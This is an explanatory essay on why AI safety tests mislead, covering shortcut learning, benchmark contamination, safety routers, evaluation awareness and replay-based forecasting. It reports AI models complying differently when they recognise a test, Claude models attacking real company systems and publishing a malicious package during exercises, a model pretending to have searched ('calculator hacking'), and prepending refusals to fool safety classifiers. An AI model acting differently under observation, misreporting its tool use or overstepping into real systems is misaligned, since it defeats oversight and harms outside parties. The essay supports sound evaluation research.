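A model can do well on the original prompts without learning much about intent. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) explains this by distinguishing a prompt's intent, which determines whether the request is harmful, from surface features such as formatting and sensitive words, which often accompany harmful requests in training data. Training tends to pick up simple patterns first, and sensitive words are a simpler pattern than intent. Once the words alone predict the right response nearly every time, little error is left to correct, so the model learns little more about intent.

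Let *w* be the share of harmful prompts that contain a trigger word. If a model refuses a share *a* of those prompts and a share *b* of the rest, its refusal rate is

w · a + (1 − w) · b.

Suppose that 95% of harmful prompts in a test contain a trigger word, but only 10% of harmful requests in real use do. A developer raises *a* from 90% to 99% and leaves *b* at 20%:

| | Harmful compliance in the test | Harmful compliance in use |
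|---|---|---|
| Old model | 13.5% | 73.0% |
| New model | 5.0% | 72.1% |
| Reduction | 63% | 1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a large and correctly measured reduction can mean almost nothing for requests with different wording.

The same shortcut can make a model refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word. The developers of XSTest, the over-refusal test with the stabbed-balloon example, attribute these refusals to *lexical overfitting*. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes this as sensitivity to certain words rather than to meaning. A test would miss both errors if all its harmful prompts contained trigger words and none of its harmless ones did.

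Classifiers that judge answers can also learn shortcuts, such as treating a refusal as a sign that an answer is harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the answers to harmful prompts in two sets of training data for safety classifiers. One set had no harmful answers that included a refusal, and the other had 114, or 0.26% of the answers examined. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of harmful answers led all seven classifiers tested to pass some of them as harmless, perhaps because their training data had similar gaps.

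Test prompts can also enter the training data, which researchers call *contamination*. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new tests to code repositories, forums and other datasets. A developer who removes the original may therefore still collect a copy. Even a test with restricted access can leak if a developer trains on the outputs of a model that was exposed to it. Many prompts in safety tests come from other safety tests. For instance, 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts come directly from AdvBench.

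*SORRY-Bench* (2024), another public refusal test, warns that others might train on its prompts, but says it is unclear whether this would become as serious a problem for safety tests as for tests of ability. The doubt is reasonable, since training on a web page that contains a harmful request doesn't teach a model to refuse it. The score is more likely to improve if the training data pairs that request, or a close copy, with a refusal.

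One suggested remedy is a private set of prompts, which would expose a model that had memorised the public ones. It would be less likely to expose a model that had learned their style, because the people writing the private set may use the same trigger words.

### New categories of request

A test can also mislead when it doesn't cover the subjects people ask about. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) studied this in *False Floors* using *safety routers*, programs that choose which of several models answers each request. Researchers usually compare a router with the single safest model, and Bhatti and Vaddina asked how to choose that model.

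The main comparisons reused models' answers and the verdicts on them from published evaluations, unchanged. They differed only in how they divided the requests into one group for choosing a model and another for scoring it. One version divided the requests at random, which put every category of harm in both groups. The other kept whole categories out of the first group, so the chosen model was scored on kinds of request that had not been used to choose it.

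A model chosen in advance can't do better than one chosen from the final scores. The difference between their rates of harmful answers is the *selection cost*. For 44 models tested on 393 HarmBench requests in seven categories, taken from Stanford's HELM Safety collection, the selection cost was 3.1 percentage points when the requests were divided at random and 11.3 points when the new requests came from new categories. In the second case, the models that looked safest in advance gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests on average, although for each group of new requests at least one of the 44 models gave none.

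Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven datasets, this time choosing between two models and averaging over many pairs:

| Dataset | Models × test items | Cost, random division | Cost, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench in HELM Safety | 44 × 393 | 0.26 points | 4.54 points |
| *SORRY-Bench* | 43 × 44 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 × 5,694 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench, separate release | 19 × 2,210 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
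| XSTest in HELM Safety | 44 × 200 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Simple Safety Tests in HELM Safety | 44 × 99 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| XSTest with human labels | 5 × 200 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The first three met the standard that Bhatti and Vaddina set in advance, but the separate HarmBench release met only a standard they added later. The effect was large in only one of the seven.

The conclusion that routers do worse than a single model when the categories are new did not hold. The router gave 3.6 to 8.2 points more harmful answers on the HELM requests than the model chosen in hindsight, depending on the number of models. It gave 0.7 to 3.1 points fewer on average than a model chosen in advance. Even this advantage was limited, because the router usually sent every request to the same model, and the median difference was zero.

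New categories also made it harder to predict which requests would draw harmful answers. Given one request that drew a harmful answer and one that didn't, a predictor scored the first higher about 86% of the time with familiar categories and 65% of the time with new ones. Guessing would give 50%.

The older conclusions held when the categories stayed the same. Choosing a model in advance was then only slightly worse than choosing one in hindsight, and the router beat even the model chosen in hindsight. Choosing in hindsight also gave no advantage with all 20 models in LLMRouterBench, the routing benchmark whose method prompted the study.

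The size of the effect is uncertain. Bhatti and Vaddina counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges did, but under one of those judges alone, the effect falls from 11.3 points to 1.2. Much of the effect for pairs of models comes from copyright requests. Without them, the additional effect of new categories falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. The chat data are in English and mostly consist of single messages. None of the predictors Bhatti and Vaddina proposed in advance identified which datasets would show a large effect, so a developer can't tell beforehand whether a safety ranking will carry over to new subjects.

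### Recognising a test

Realistic wording and subjects may not be enough if a model recognises a test and answers more cautiously than usual. Researchers often measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in the reasoning it writes before answering. The count misses any recognition the model doesn't write down.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran each of 55 harmful prompts 500 times on the open model Qwen3-32B. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning described the user as testing its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning described the user as testing its safety.

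Awareness may not have caused the refusals, because a prompt that looks more dangerous may both suggest a test and deserve a refusal. If it did cause them, and the overall refusal rate would otherwise have been 34.7%, awareness raised that rate by 10 points, to the observed 44.7%. Zhuang and Aranguri chose the prompts that produced the most awareness, so the effect on an ordinary test would probably be smaller.

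To look for a cause, the researchers inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. Compliance rates differed by up to 21.9 points depending on whether the sentences described a test of ability or a test of refusal. This shows that the framing affected compliance, but the paper contradicts itself about which framing raised it.

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, changed awareness inside the model. They trained a probe to recognise the internal activity that accompanies reasoning about a test, then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that activity. They measured compliance on 150 harmful tasks, such as forging documents, that required the model to use a tool. Each task had one version that named a real institution and another that named an obviously invented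 one. These are the compliance rates for the real names:

| Model | Unchanged | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Qwen3 complied twice as often when it was less aware of being tested, which is the result that safety testers worry about. The other two models complied slightly less often, though with 150 tasks those drops could be due to chance. They complied much more often when Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened their awareness, possibly because a model that thinks it is in a test may conclude that nobody will get hurt. All three unchanged models also complied more often when the institution was invented, so a test full of obviously fake names could overstate harmful compliance.

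The same edits did not significantly change compliance on 100 HarmBench requests, according to an automated judge. Edits like these may also change more than awareness. Zhuang and Aranguri cite a replication in which unrelated changes to a model's activity sometimes worked as well as those meant to suppress awareness. The evidence on harmful compliance therefore shows that awareness can distort a test, but not how much or in which direction for a given model.

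Awareness of being tested is easier to find in tests of other misconduct, such as deceiving overseers or cheating on a task. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, searched the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for statements that it was being evaluated. They found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of answers on such tests, compared with 0.018% of real ChatGPT conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

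Models can also make the reverse error and treat the real world as a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

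In July Anthropic explained that the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. The September assessment found that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The models acted recklessly during an assigned exercise rather than complying with a user's harmful request, but Anthropic's tests before release still failed to predict this behaviour.

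Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

### Forecasts checked after release

A developer can check directly whether its tests predict behaviour by counting failures again after release. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. To forecast a new model's behaviour, they took real conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader counted the bad replies, then graded the new model's real replies the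 same way after release.

They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern content, including hate, help with crimes, self-harm and emotional reliance. The others mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

The study also compared real use with the fixed tests of difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards, which resemble those behind its October 2025 reductions. These are the results for the eight kinds of content on which GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in the fixed tests:

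| Kind of content | Bad replies in the fixed test | Bad replies per 100,000 in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% (−87%) | 38.0 → 17.8 (−53%) |
| Help with non-violent crime | 16.3% → 7.7% (−53%) | 23.6 → 13.2 (−44%) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% → 0.9% (−90%) | 9.4 → 7.2 (−23%) |
| Harassment | 29.4% → 19.0% (−35%) | 70.4 → 56.0 (−20%) |
| Self-harm | 7.2% → 4.7% (−35%) | 5.5 → 5.0 (−9%) |
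| Graphic violence | 14.5% → 9.1% (−37%) | 11.3 → 11.4 (+1%) |
| Help with violent crime | 4.1% → 2.1% (−49%) | 19.7 → 24.9 (+26%) |
| Other sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% (−41%) | 53.0 → 88.7 (+67%) |

In all eight rows, the fixed test showed a bigger improvement than real use did. The same was true of the two improvements it recorded from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. For help with non-violent crime, failures fell from 7.7% to zero in the test but by only 14% in real use.

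Choosing prompts that earlier models failed would produce this kind of exaggeration, but some of the differences have other causes. The samples for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations each, so help with violent crime rose from roughly 39 cases to 50, which could be due to chance. The rise in sexual content, from about 106 cases to 177, is too large to be due to chance. Rates in real use also depend on what people ask. For a typical category, they varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next.

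Replaying real conversations gave better forecasts than the fixed tests. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of content in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the fixed tests in 7. Three of the fixed tests' six misses were for extremism, where they recorded no failures for any model.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours that changed substantially, and its forecasts were closer than that assumption for eight of them.

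The method's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The method also predicted that replies encouraging emotional reliance would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 32.1. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test software and the real product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

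The team revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, though before looking at the results, and later corrected two mistakes that had made the competing forecasts look worse. It therefore does not treat the advantage over the fixed tests as confirmed.

Replayed conversations also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. When asked to identify tests, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations and 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

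People outside OpenAI can use a less accurate version of the method. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. The estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

Both versions can miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more risky conversations and correcting for the imbalance afterwards. That would help with known dangers, but none of the 20 categories is specifically about hacking or chemical or biological weapons.

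New attackers are harder to account for, because the replayed conversations come from people who were talking to an older model and can't include jailbreaks invented after the new model's release. The users also never see the new model's replies, so the method can't capture how an attacker would adapt to them. The data also exclude the API, where someone running an automated attack would probably work.
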